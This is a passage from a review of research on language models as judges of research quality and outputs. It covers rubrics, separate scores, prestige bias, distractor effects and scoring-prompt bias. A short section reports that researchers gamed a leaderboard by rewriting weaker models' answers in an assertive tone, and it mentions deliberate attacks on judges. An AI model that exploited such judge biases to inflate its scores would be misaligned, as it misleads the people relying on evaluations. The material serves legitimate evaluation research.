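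The order of the proposals also affected the models in TASTE. Reversing it changed the probability a model gave to a proposal by an average of 4 percentage points for Fable 5 and 25 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, since repeating the same prompt moved Fable 5's estimates by 4 points and Qwen3.7-Max's by 16. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though Baig and colleagues had averaged the two orders before measuring accuracy. Averaging stops a model from systematically favouring one position, but it can't produce a good judgment if the model's preference depended mostly on position.

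### The seed question as an implicit frame

A written rubric helped some models. It raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, while both still gave only an overall verdict. Other models gained little, and Sonnet 5 lost three points. So explaining what "better" means can fix part of the problem with asking "which is better?", without separate scores.

According to the rubric, every proposal answered its seed question well enough, and researchers were to judge the ideas themselves instead of how well they answered the question. Baig and colleagues noticed that models often judged how well the proposals answered the question anyway. They had each model write a justification of about 100 words before giving its probability, and then had Fable 5 classify whether the verdict rested mainly on fit to the question. Across five leading models, the verdict did so in 42%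 of justifications for pairs that shared a seed question, against 5% for pairs with different questions. The difference makes sense, because two answers to the same question are easy to rank by how well they answer it.

Removing the question from the prompt gives stronger evidence than the models' written justifications, which may not reveal what produced a verdict. On pairs that shared a question, the five models' average accuracy rose from 29% to 47% when the prompt left it out. Their average accuracy on the other pairs did not change. Outside researchers had agreed with 82% of the labels on the shared-question pairs, so poor labels probably don't explain the models' low scores.

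There were only 18 of these pairs, so 17 percentage points is about three pairs. Of all 19 models, 16 improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. But every model judged the same 18 pairs, so these results are much weaker evidence than 19 independent tests would be. A few unusual proposals could have produced most of the effect. The five models also improved only from well below chance to slightly below it.

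Accuracy below chance is surprising because a standard unrelated to the researchers' preferences should give about 50%. The low figure may be an accident of a small sample. Researchers may also have disliked some of the proposals that answered the question most directly. In one recorded discussion, a researcher marked a proposal down for "just executing the prompt", which the researcher saw as a lack of novelty. If that reaction was common, a model that rewarded fit to the question would often pick the proposal that researchers liked less.

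Hiding the question is a crude remedy, because a judge may need it to understand what a proposal is for. It raised Fable 5's accuracy on the 18 pairs from 31% to 47% but lowered it on the other 74 from 69% to 61%, so the model did slightly worse overall. The rubric required judges to read the question without rewarding the proposal that answered it better, and the models seem to have had difficulty with this.

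### Would separate scores have helped?

Baig and colleagues ran one analysis that comes close to answering the question. In separate calls, they asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. They then correlated these judgments with the models' overall preferences and with the researchers' labels.

| Model's judgment of | Correlation with its own overall preference | Correlation with researchers' labels |
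|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models' overall preferences mostly followed their judgments of importance, which hardly predicted the labels. Their judgments of novelty predicted the labels much better but had almost no connection to their overall preferences. This was clearest for Opus 4.8, whose novelty judgments had a correlation of 0.51 with the labels and −0.04 with its own overall preferences. In the terms of the worked example, the models could score novelty reasonably well on these pairs but gave it a weight near zero.

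This is a better argument for separate scores than the 18 pairs are, because it uses the whole benchmark. It still doesn't test them, because Baig and colleagues did not combine the three judgments into a prediction and measure its accuracy. Doing so would require choosing weights, and weights fitted to 92 overlapping pairs, with over a third of the labels from one person, might not work for other researchers or proposals. Novelty may also be a proxy for something else the researchers liked, such as ambition. That would fit the negative figures for tractability, which suggest that both researchers and models preferred harder projects.

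The analysis also does not show whether separate scores would remove the bias towards the seed question, because the calls for those scores did not include the question. A direct test would keep the question in the prompt and ask for the high-level score and the approach score in separate calls. Their average, the researchers' own default rule, could then replace the overall verdict on the same 92 pairs. If a model gave extra points on both dimensions to whichever proposal answered the question better, averaging would preserve the bias, just as it preserved the bonus for polish when that raised both of report B's scores. The models had already been told to set the question aside, and scoring one dimension at a time might not make them any better at following that instruction. Comparing the model's component scores with the researchers' own would show whether the extra points went to the idea,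 the approach or both.

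## Research scored separately for rigour and usefulness

The labels in TASTE came only from experts' overall scores. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their reports, routinely collects separate ratings as well as overall ones. It mostly covers economics and social science papers that its staff expect to matter for policy, and it doesn't accept or reject them.

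Evaluators rate each paper overall and in six categories: methods; claims and evidence; relevance to global priorities; advancing knowledge and practice; logic and communication; and open and collaborative science. Each rating is a percentile relative to all serious research in the same area that the evaluator has come across in the past three years. Evaluators add a range that they are 90% sure contains the right value. They also name the tier of journal that should publish the paper and the tier that probably will.

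Two of the categories concern rigour. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Public Research Evaluation*, describe "methods" as covering justification, validity and robustness, and "claims and evidence" as covering how strong the evidence is and how well the paper characterises it. Relevance to global priorities is the closest category to usefulness, and its longer heading also mentions usefulness for practitioners. Advancing knowledge and practice involves both rigour and usefulness. The usefulness category itself combines different things, since a paper on one country's tax forms might help its tax office a great deal but matter little to the world. *LLM vs. Human Ratings*, an early analysis of the data, describes combining separate human ratings for real-world relevance and global priorities into one.

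### How closely a model matched the experts

Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave 60 working papers to GPT-5 Pro and compared its ratings with those of human evaluators for the 45 that had both sets of ratings. The model received each paper as a PDF, with a prompt based on the evaluators' guidelines. The prompt told it to ignore the authors' identities and institutions, write an assessment of about 1,000 words, and then give all the ratings in the same call. The model also had to check that its ratings fitted the assessment.

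The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two sets of ratings put the papers in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Category | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average | GPT-5 Pro's average difference from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall assessment | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 points |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
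| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
| Open and collaborative science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

The two columns of correlations are not directly comparable, because the average of two experts' ratings is less noisy than one expert's rating. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this in the overall ratings, which lowers the model's correlation from 0.52 to 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 between two experts. The same correction would give about 0.45 for methods and 0.33 for relevance. On these papers, GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as closely as another expert did, and possibly more closely on relevance.

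The experts agreed more about methods than about relevance, whereas the experts in *InsightPro* agreed least about soundness. With only about 37 pairs of experts, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so the order of the categories could easily change in a larger sample. As in *Ideation Arena*, experts agreed no more on any named category than on overall quality.

The online appendix, *Appendix A — Results*, compares the overall ratings of six models. On the 33 papers that Claude Opus 4.6 rated, the correlation with the experts' average was 0.55 for GPT-5 Pro, 0.48 for Opus 4.6, 0.45 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rated only five and eight of those papers, too few for a useful estimate. A GPT-5 Pro review cost about $1, while The Unjournal pays each human evaluator several hundred dollars.

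### Did the model's ratings move together?

In one case they did, and it resembles report B from the worked example. Two experts evaluated a 2024 paper by Williams and colleagues that maps where forests could regrow. Their ratings averaged 25 for methods, 30 for claims and evidence, and 75 for relevance, so they considered it a weak study of an important question. GPT-5 Pro rated the paper near the top on all three, with scores of 90, 92 and 95.

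Both experts had noticed that information about the outcome had leaked into the data used to predict it. The paper predicted forest regrowth between 2000 and 2016 partly from a map of land use in 2015, by which time many of the regrown areas already counted as forest. When Reinstein and colleagues later asked GPT-5 Pro in a chat specifically to look for methodological errors, it found this leak. So the model could recognise the flaw, but it didn't lower its methods rating accordingly when it had to rate everything at once. The comparison isn't controlled, since the chat prompt differed in other ways and the researchers chose this paper because the gap was so large.

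A wider check would correlate the seven ratings with one another across all the papers, separately for experts and for the model. Klotzbücher and colleagues mention halo effects as a known problem with model scores but don't publish these correlations, which would be easy to calculate from their public data. The Unjournal's *Appendix B — Grant Proposal* includes a plan to study how ratings on separate dimensions predict overall assessments.

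They do report that the model's ratings stay closer to the middle of the scale than the experts' ratings. In Reinstein and colleagues' earlier analysis of about 40 papers, the standard deviation of methods ratings was 18 points for experts and 11 for the model, and for relevance ratings it was 15 and 10. This compression makes a model's ratings for a paper look alike, but it isn't a halo effect. If a judge halved every score's distance from the middle of the scale, its scores for rigour and usefulness would be closer together but exactly as correlated as before.

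The prompt may nevertheless have encouraged a halo effect. The model had to write one assessment before giving any ratings, then keep all the ratings consistent with that assessment. The human evaluators also wrote one report and rated every category, so their ratings could have the same problem. A fair test of the model would be to request the methods and relevance ratings in separate calls and see whether the Williams paper still gets 90 and 95.

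### Prestige and the separate ratings

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) used a much larger sample. They asked four models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemma and LLaMA families, to rate 1,220 economics papers, some of them AI-generated. For one prompt, the models rated whether a leading journal should publish the paper, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). For another, they rated its originality, rigour, scope and impact, and the likelihood that AI had written it.

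They then varied the authors' names and institutions on 330 of the papers, so that the same text appeared anonymously, under the names of prominent economists or under invented names. Compared with the anonymous version, a prominent male economist's name raised GPT's recommendation by 0.39 points, Gemma's by 0.40 and LLaMA's by 0.23. For GPT, that was more than the 0.30-point gap between papers from the 25 top-ranked journals and those from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Claude showed no clear effect of famous names, but it rated papers attributed to MIT 0.12 points higher.

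Pataranutaporn and colleagues report the effects of prestige only on the publication recommendation, so their results don't show whether it also raised the ratings for rigour. The same text is equally rigorous whoever wrote it, so any such increase would be an error. If prestige raised all four ratings equally, separate scores would offer no protection, as with polish in the worked example. Running the altered papers through the second prompt would show whether this happens with these models.

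An earlier version of the study comes a little closer, because it asked GPT-4o-mini separate questions about predicted citations, funding, conference acceptance, awards and tenure. The model judged 30 papers, each under 300 combinations of name and institution. Affiliation with Harvard, MIT or the London School of Economics raised its scores on all five questions. But prestige may help to predict all these forms of success. A famous author's paper may well get more citations than the same paper by an unknown author.

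The earlier version also tested a more detailed prompt for the publication recommendation, which listed qualities expected of a leading journal, such as methodological rigour and good data, and noted that papers by well-known authors tend to attract more attention and scrutiny. The advantage for Harvard and MIT remained at about two percentage points in the chance of acceptance. Naming the criteria while asking for a single verdict therefore didn't remove the bias here, although the model may have taken the sentence about well-known authors as a hint that fame should count. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend removing the authors' details before the model sees the paper, which works for either kind of score.

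They also examined how the four ratings related to the recommendation. Each number under a quality in this table is the change in the six-point recommendation associated with one extra point for that quality, when the other three are held fixed.

| Model | Originality | Rigour | Scope | Impact | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 22.5% |
| Claude | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 28.1% |
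| Gemma | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 25.1% |
| LLaMA | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 20.5% |

The four ratings together explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in recommendations. Some of the rest is probably random variation and rounding, since the recommendation had only six possible values. Much of it could also come from influences the ratings don't capture, such as a general impression of the paper.

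For GPT, Claude and Gemma, originality and rigour each helped predict the recommendation with the other held fixed. This is only weak evidence that they measure different things. Two noisy measurements of the same quality would also both get positive weights, because together they estimate it better than either does alone. LLaMA's weight for rigour has a standard error of 0.50, about ten times those of the other models, probably because LLaMA gave nearly every paper the same rigour score and so barely distinguished careful papers from careless ones.

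The published prompt for the impact rating has the model rate the paper's originality on a scale from minimal to maximum impact, which looks like a copying error. A model could reasonably have rated either quality. Even with "originality" corrected to "impact", none of the four ratings measures whether practitioners could use the findings, so this study provides more evidence about separating rigour from originality than about separating rigour from usefulness.

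### How the NIH separates importance from rigour

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has made a similar separation for human reviewers. Its new framework applies to most research project grants with due dates from 25 January 2025. Reviewers used to score five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* groups them into three factors:

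1. Importance of the research covers significance and innovation, and reviewers score it from 1 to 9.
2. Rigour and feasibility covers the approach, also scored from 1 to 9.
3. Expertise and resources covers the investigators and their environment. Reviewers mark these as appropriate or describe what is missing, and they give no score.

NIH (2023) gave two main reasons for the change. Researchers had complained that peer review was too complex and that checking compliance with policies distracted reviewers from scientific merit. They also thought reputation had too much influence. Replacing two scores with a check for gaps is meant to make reviewers ask whether the team can do the project, instead of how distinguished the team is. Reviewers who find the expertise appropriate can't add a comment in that section, so they can't use it to praise a famous laboratory.

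Reviewers still give an overall impact score, which reflects how likely the project is to have a sustained, powerful influence on its field. In a guide for reviewers, NIH (2025) told them not to average the two factor scores. Importance limits how good the overall score can be, and weaknesses in the other factors can only make it worse. On the NIH scale 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor, so the rule amounts to

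$$\text{overall impact} = \text{importance} + \text{penalty}, \qquad \text{penalty} \ge 0.$$

Suppose a proposal like report A gets a 6 for importance and a 1 for rigour, while one like report B gets a 2 and a 5. Both average 3.5. Under the NIH rule, A can't do better than 6, because excellent methods can't make an unimportant question important. B does better than A unless the reviewer adds a penalty of at least four points to B's score. The reviewer still decides the size of the penalty, so part of the implicit frame remains.

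The NIH's documents on the new framework don't report how strongly the two factor scores correlate, how well they predict the overall impact score, or whether reputation now matters less. Even if the factor scores predicted the overall score well, reviewers might not have built it from them, since they could have formed an overall opinion first and chosen factor scores to match.

The definitions of the two factors also overlap. Importance includes the rigour of the study's scientific background, and feasibility includes whether the potential for major advances justifies a risky plan. A proposal based on weak earlier studies could therefore lose points on both factors without any halo effect.

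### Different evidence for each score

Rigour and usefulness often depend on different information, and a judge can look for each separately. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) evaluates research ideas this way, with one module for soundness and another for contribution. The soundness module lists the methods in a proposal, finds papers that used similar ones, and reads those papers' methods and results for evidence that the plan will or won't work. The contribution module searches more widely but reads only abstracts, and compares the idea with each paper it selects. Its final prompt forbids discussion of the methods' soundness.

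*Evaluating research quality with large language models*, which tested older ChatGPT models, supports using different evidence for different scores. It concludes that abstracts contain too little information to assess rigour thoroughly but may give strong hints about originality and significance. It also suggests that full texts may have confused the models. A judge could therefore predict a paper's overall quality rating fairly well while having hardly any basis for scoring its rigour separately.

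Moussa and colleagues tested ScholarEval on 117 ideas from papers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. They turned the papers' original peer reviews into 1,076 points about soundness or contribution, which subject experts checked. Another model scored how well each system's feedback covered each point, from 1 to 5. ScholarEval averaged 2.77 with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.18 for that model alone and 2.33 for the best competing research tool. In a blind study, 18 experts completed 46 evaluations and found ScholarEval's feedback more useful than that of OpenAI's Deep Research.

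These results are good evidence that the system gives better feedback, but they don't show that separating soundness from contribution helped. The competing models had to follow a similar template that broke the idea down into methods and types of contribution, so they used separate headings too. Moussa and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, such as the summaries of earlier results, and coverage fell each time, but they didn't test the separation itself by merging the two modules. They also didn't check whether the soundness score matched experts' views of soundness better than it matched experts' views of contribution. Contribution here also means an advance on earlier work, which may not be useful to anyone.

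Separate evidence can even make two scores differ for the wrong reason. Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that the system may misjudge a method that nobody has yet shown to work. A very original method could then get a low soundness score simply because few earlier papers discuss it.

### Testing whether two scores measure two things

A judge who gives separate scores for rigour and usefulness may not be measuring two different qualities. A low correlation between the scores doesn't prove that they differ in what they measure, because two columns of random numbers would have a low correlation too. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a better test in 1959: a score should agree more closely with an independent measurement of the same quality than with measurements of other qualities.

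With two experts per paper, this means comparing one expert's methods rating with the other's ratings for both methods and relevance. Using different people guards against a halo effect, though good writing could still impress both experts. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two methods ratings and $U_1$ and $U_2$ the two relevance ratings, and if both categories really measured a single quality plus independent errors, the correlation across categories would be

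$$r(M_1, U_2) = \sqrt{r(M_1, M_2) \times r(U_1, U_2)}.$$

With The Unjournal's figures, that is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.13}$, or about 0.22. If methods and relevance were unrelated, it would be 0. With 37 pairs of experts, the standard error is about 0.17, so the existing data could hardly distinguish a single quality from two unrelated ones. A clear answer would probably take well over a hundred papers, mainly because experts agree so little about relevance.

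The same test works for a model. GPT-5 Pro's methods ratings correlated at 0.54 with the experts' methods ratings, but Klotzbücher and colleagues report correlations only between ratings in the same category. If the model's methods ratings predicted the experts' relevance ratings just as well, the 0.54 would be poor evidence that it was judging methods in particular.

Researchers can also change one quality of a paper and see which scores change. They could introduce a data leak like the one in the Williams paper into a sound paper, then have a judge rate both versions. The rigour score should fall. The usefulness score may fall too, because wrong findings are of little use, unless the question tells the judge to assume the findings are correct. The NIH similarly tells reviewers to judge importance as if the project will succeed. A developer could ask how useful the findings would be if they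 were correct. With that wording, the usefulness score should stay about the same, and a large drop would suggest a halo effect.

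## How irrelevant style affects comparisons and single scores

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant style sways a judge more when it compares two outputs or when it scores each one alone. They made edits that should not affect the judgement, so any change would be an error. For example, rewriting a sound paper in a more confident tone should not change its rigour score, whereas planting a data leak in it should lower that score.

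### How the tests work

A distractor is a feature that has nothing to do with the stated criterion but may still sway the judge. Let $x$ be the task, $p$ the criterion, $y$ a response, and $y_f$ the same response after an edit that adds the distractor $f$. If $p(y)$ stands for how well a response really meets the criterion, and $R(y \mid x, p)$ for the judge's evaluation of it, distracted evaluation means that

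$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad \text{although} \quad p(y) = p(y_f).$$

When two versions of an output differ only in irrelevant style, a judge influenced by that style gives them different scores if it scores each one separately. If it compares them directly, it picks one when it should declare a tie.

Tripathi and colleagues used assertiveness, flattery and prolixity (wordiness, including difficult vocabulary) as distractors. One original answer gave 15 as the number of people who boarded a bus. In the assertive version, this number was "indisputable", and the flattering version opened with thanks for an interesting problem.

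The fixed-quality test needs two responses that meet the criterion equally well. For this, the researchers adapted 400 prompts from IFEval so that each combined an easy question with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program can check these rules, so two responses that obey all three are equal on the criterion, whatever their tone. The variable-quality test gives the distractor to a worse response. Here the researchers had GPT-4 write responses that broke one, two or all three rules, made them assertive, and paired them with a plain response that broke none. The judge fails if

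$$R(y_{\text{high}} \mid x, p) < R(y_{\text{low}+f} \mid x, p).$$

MT-Bench answers are open-ended, and no program can check their quality. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, added a distractor to the losing answer, and asked the judge to compare them again. They counted a flip only if the altered answer now won outright.

The four judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. All four date from 2024 and are far behind current models. For comparisons, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and combined the probabilities it gave to A, B and a tie. For single scores, they averaged the seven points of the scale, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

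### Flips and ties

| Judge | Flips, comparison | Flips, single scores | Ties on matched responses, comparison | Ties on matched responses, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, preferences flipped in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of single-score cases. The large models were no more resistant than the small ones.

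All three distractors produced almost the same flip rate in comparisons, between 34.9% and 35.5%. That is a little suspicious, because flattery and difficult vocabulary have little in common. However, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the answers for all three, and it is a much stronger model than most of those that wrote the originals. It may have improved the prose in ways unrelated to the distractor. A control group of answers that o3-mini rewrote in a neutral tone would show how much of the 35% comes from rewriting alone. The gap between the formats is harder to explain by better prose, since both used the same rewritten answers.

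On the instruction-following prompts, judges in both formats were asked only how well a response obeyed the formatting rules, not for an overall preference. The difference in tie rates, 2–7% when judges compared responses and 85–93% when they scored them alone, therefore comes from the comparison itself and isn't evidence about how many dimensions a judge should score. It also shows that naming a criterion isn't enough to remove distraction. Judges comparing two responses that obeyed every rule nearly always chose one, even though they could declare a tie and were instructed to ignore length. A developer who replaces "which report is better?" with "which report is more rigorous?" could still get the more confident report.

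Naming a criterion may also make a judge's preferences slightly more consistent. In a separate experiment with two older Llama 3 judges, Tripathi and colleagues looked for cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. The smaller judge did this in 10.8% of cases when asked about overall quality and 8.5% when asked about following instructions. For the larger judge, the rates were 7.6% and 6.0%.

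### Are single scores robust or just coarse?

A judge that gave every response a 5 would get perfect results on both tests in the table, because it would never flip and would always tie, but it would be useless. Real judges have a milder form of this problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), ratings of single responses bunched near the top of the scale and often tied, even when one response was known to be preferred.

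Coarse scoring alone could produce tie rates close to those Tripathi and colleagues found, even if the judge were equally biased in both formats. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.1 points to a judge's assessment of a response in either format. When the judge compares two otherwise equal responses, the assertive one wins every time. When it scores each response alone and rounds to a whole number, the extra 0.1 changes the score only if the assessment was already just below a rounding boundary, which happens about one time in ten. The two scores are therefore identical in about 90% of pairs.

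Rounding wouldn't remove the bias either, because one score in ten would rise by a whole point and the average would still rise by 0.1. A model that always writes assertively would therefore gain whenever a developer averages its scores over many tasks, just as report B gained from its bonus for polish.

Tripathi and colleagues do not explain why so many scores were identical, when probability-weighted averages should hardly ever match exactly. Rounding the averages would produce such ties. One of their published examples suggests that some ties may also have been mistakes. The rules in that example forbid the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive version contains "no" twice, so it should have scored lower than the original.

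The results of Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, are similarly hard to interpret. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared and scored pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, with 50 runs per task in each format. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers typically differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges still picked winners. About 14% of their verdicts went against the majority for the same pair, and for one pair 56% did. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. But the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, so the scores had little room to show a difference that the judge might have seen side by side.

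The variable-quality test is better evidence that single scores resist distraction, because tied scores from a coarse judge don't count as correct. The judge has to rank the response that obeys every rule above the one that doesn't. With plain responses, the two large judges generally did this in both formats. When the worse response was assertive, their comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while their single scores stayed about as accurate as before. A bonus of 0.1 points is too small to outweigh a broken rule, so comparison must have made the tone count for more or the rules for less. However, this part of the study covered only assertiveness, and breaking one rule out of three is a fairly large fault.

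### Judging each output before comparing them

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides a second check on the coarseness objection. It uses 319 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. One instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct response describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the better-looking one lists applications in medicine, finance and transport. Single scores were again probability-weighted averages, so ties were rare, and a tie would not have helped the judge.

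The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label. PREPAIR is a method that Jeong and colleagues propose for combining the two formats.

| Judge | Single scores | Comparison | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested | 41% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% |
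| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% |

Single scores calculated as weighted averages were 2 to 16 points more accurate than comparison for all five judges tested with both methods, so coarseness does not fully explain why single scores are less affected by misleading style. The result reversed when Jeong and colleagues tested four of these judges on 358 ordinary pairs of chat responses from RewardBench, another benchmark for judges. Comparison was more accurate by about 4 to 12 points, even though the single scores were again weighted averages. Seeing both responses together seems to make judges more accurate when the better response also looks better, and less accurate when it doesn't.

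When comparisons go wrong on the misleading pairs, the judge has often noticed the worse output's flaws but given them too little weight. Jeong and colleagues asked judges to list each output's strengths and weaknesses before choosing, then read 100 explanations that had ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the output it went on to pick.

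PREPAIR keeps the comparison but has the judge think about each output separately first:

1. The judge sees the task and one output, and writes a short assessment.
2. In a separate call, it assesses the other output.
3. A final call supplies both assessments, and the judge picks a winner.

This costs extra calls, but a developer can reuse an output's assessment in every comparison that involves it.

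Jeong and colleagues report that PREPAIR improved accuracy on LLMBar by 24.48%, which is the average of the judges' relative improvements. The average gain was about 11 percentage points, ranging from 22 for Llama 3.1 to 0.3 for GPT-4o, or one pair out of 319. The gain for Llama is uncertain because another table in the paper gives its accuracy in plain comparisons as 61% instead of 49%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both did better with single scores than with PREPAIR.

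In a control condition, judges wrote the same kind of assessment for each output, but in one call that showed them both. For every judge except Llama, this was less than 3 points more accurate than plain comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, reached 38% this way and 54% with PREPAIR. Asking for separate assessments therefore isn't enough if the judge can see the other output while writing them. On MT-Bench's ordinary pairs, PREPAIR was about as accurate as comparison for two judges and around 3 points less accurate for the other two. Strong judges gained so little from PREPAIR on the misleading pairs that a developer using a current model would need to check whether it is worth the extra calls.

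### Which format is easier to manipulate?

Tripathi and colleagues also tried to game a leaderboard. They ranked the six models whose answers make up their MT-Bench data, rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in an assertive tone, and ranked all six again with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The three rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons, although the content of their answers had not improved. The shifts were smaller in the ranking based on single scores.

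The ranking based on single scores was hard to manipulate but still wrong. Before any rewriting, it put GPT-4 in the bottom three, although human voters had considered GPT-4 the best of the six.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found the opposite when they deliberately attacked older judges, which were easier to fool when they scored single outputs than when they compared them. Both findings can be true, since a judge may resist ordinary differences in tone and still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The results on distractors are more relevant to a developer comparing models that differ only in their writing habits. Single scores offer less reassurance if the models' makers know about the judge and have a reason to exploit it.

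### Biases that single scores bring

The layout of a judge's instructions can affect the score even when the judge scores one output without comparing it to another. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the responses fixed and changed one part of the scoring prompt at a time. Their standard prompt described the scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order and included no reference answer. The table gives the range across five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and up to four benchmarks.

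| Change to the prompt | Share of scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Describing the scores in descending or random order | 19% to 46% |
| Labelling the scores with letters or Roman numerals | 16% to 52% |
| Adding a reference answer marked as a 5 | 35% to 49% |

These are large shares, especially since Li and colleagues used settings that minimize random variation. But most of the scores that changed after a new order or new labels moved by only one point, and the new scores weren't necessarily worse. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's scores agreed slightly better with human scores when the descriptions ran from 5 down to 1 (a correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.57).

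A reference answer marked as a 5 is the clearest case of a change that helped. It altered more scores than most other changes, but it also gave some of the best agreement with human raters. References marked from 1 to 4 were riskier because several judges tended to give the response the same score as the reference. If a rubric for rigour includes only one example, an excellent one is probably the safest choice.

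Distractors favour the output that contains them. The layout of the scoring prompt is the same for every output, but it can still change their ranking if it affects some scores more than others. An equal rise in all scores would leave the ranking the same, though it would affect which outputs reach a pass mark and how their scores compare with those from other scoring prompts. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once with the score descriptions in a fixed order and once with an average over ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Some of this may come from ties, since a fixed order gives nearly the same whole number on every run, while an average over several orders can separate tied answers.

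Scoring several dimensions in one call adds another source of error. Xu and colleagues changed the order in which a prompt listed its criteria, and a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest effect was 0.8 points on a five-point scale. So a report could get a different score for rigour because the question about usefulness came first. Scoring each dimension in its own call would avoid this, as would averaging scores over a few random orders.

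Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias from the order of the score descriptions by changing the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding a worked reference point for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

### Tests on newer judges

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested both formats on more recent judges, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using recorded speech instead of text. In one experiment they raised a clip's volume by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder one, which won 58% of the time on average, counting a tie as half a win. Single scores mostly did not reflect the change. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the two versions identical scores even though it preferred the louder clip in comparisons, as the coarseness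 objection predicts.

Human listeners also preferred the louder clip, choosing it 61% of the time, so a judge that copied human preferences would have the same bias. The judges and listeners differed more clearly on wording. When two clips expressed the same meaning, the judges chose the more elaborate sentence 71% of the time, compared with 55% for listeners. Lengthening the shorter clip with silence or repeated words didn't make it win, which suggests that the judges were responding to the richer wording and not to the length.

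Whether a speaker sounded happy, sad or angry still affected the scores of four of the five judges that gave single scores. The judges' explanations seldom mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so a developer who reads only the explanations would probably miss the problem.

Other 2026 studies test text, but only in comparisons. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. This bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Readability alone doesn't seem to explain the stronger preferences. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73%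 to 97% of the time.

The same study found little position bias, at most 0.04, but length bias varied by judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred answers with extra filler (0.40), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). *Reliability without Validity* (2026), whose judges include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges in its bias tests on MT-Bench, and warns against applying that result to other tasks or rubrics. The two studies measured length bias differently, so the second doesn't show that newer judges would be unaffected by Soumik's filler.

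Soumik also had the judges score both answers' accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning while giving an overall verdict. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, this changed their agreement with human preferences by between −1 and +2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The judges' verdicts didn't have to follow from their five scores, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if a formula had picked the winner from those scores.

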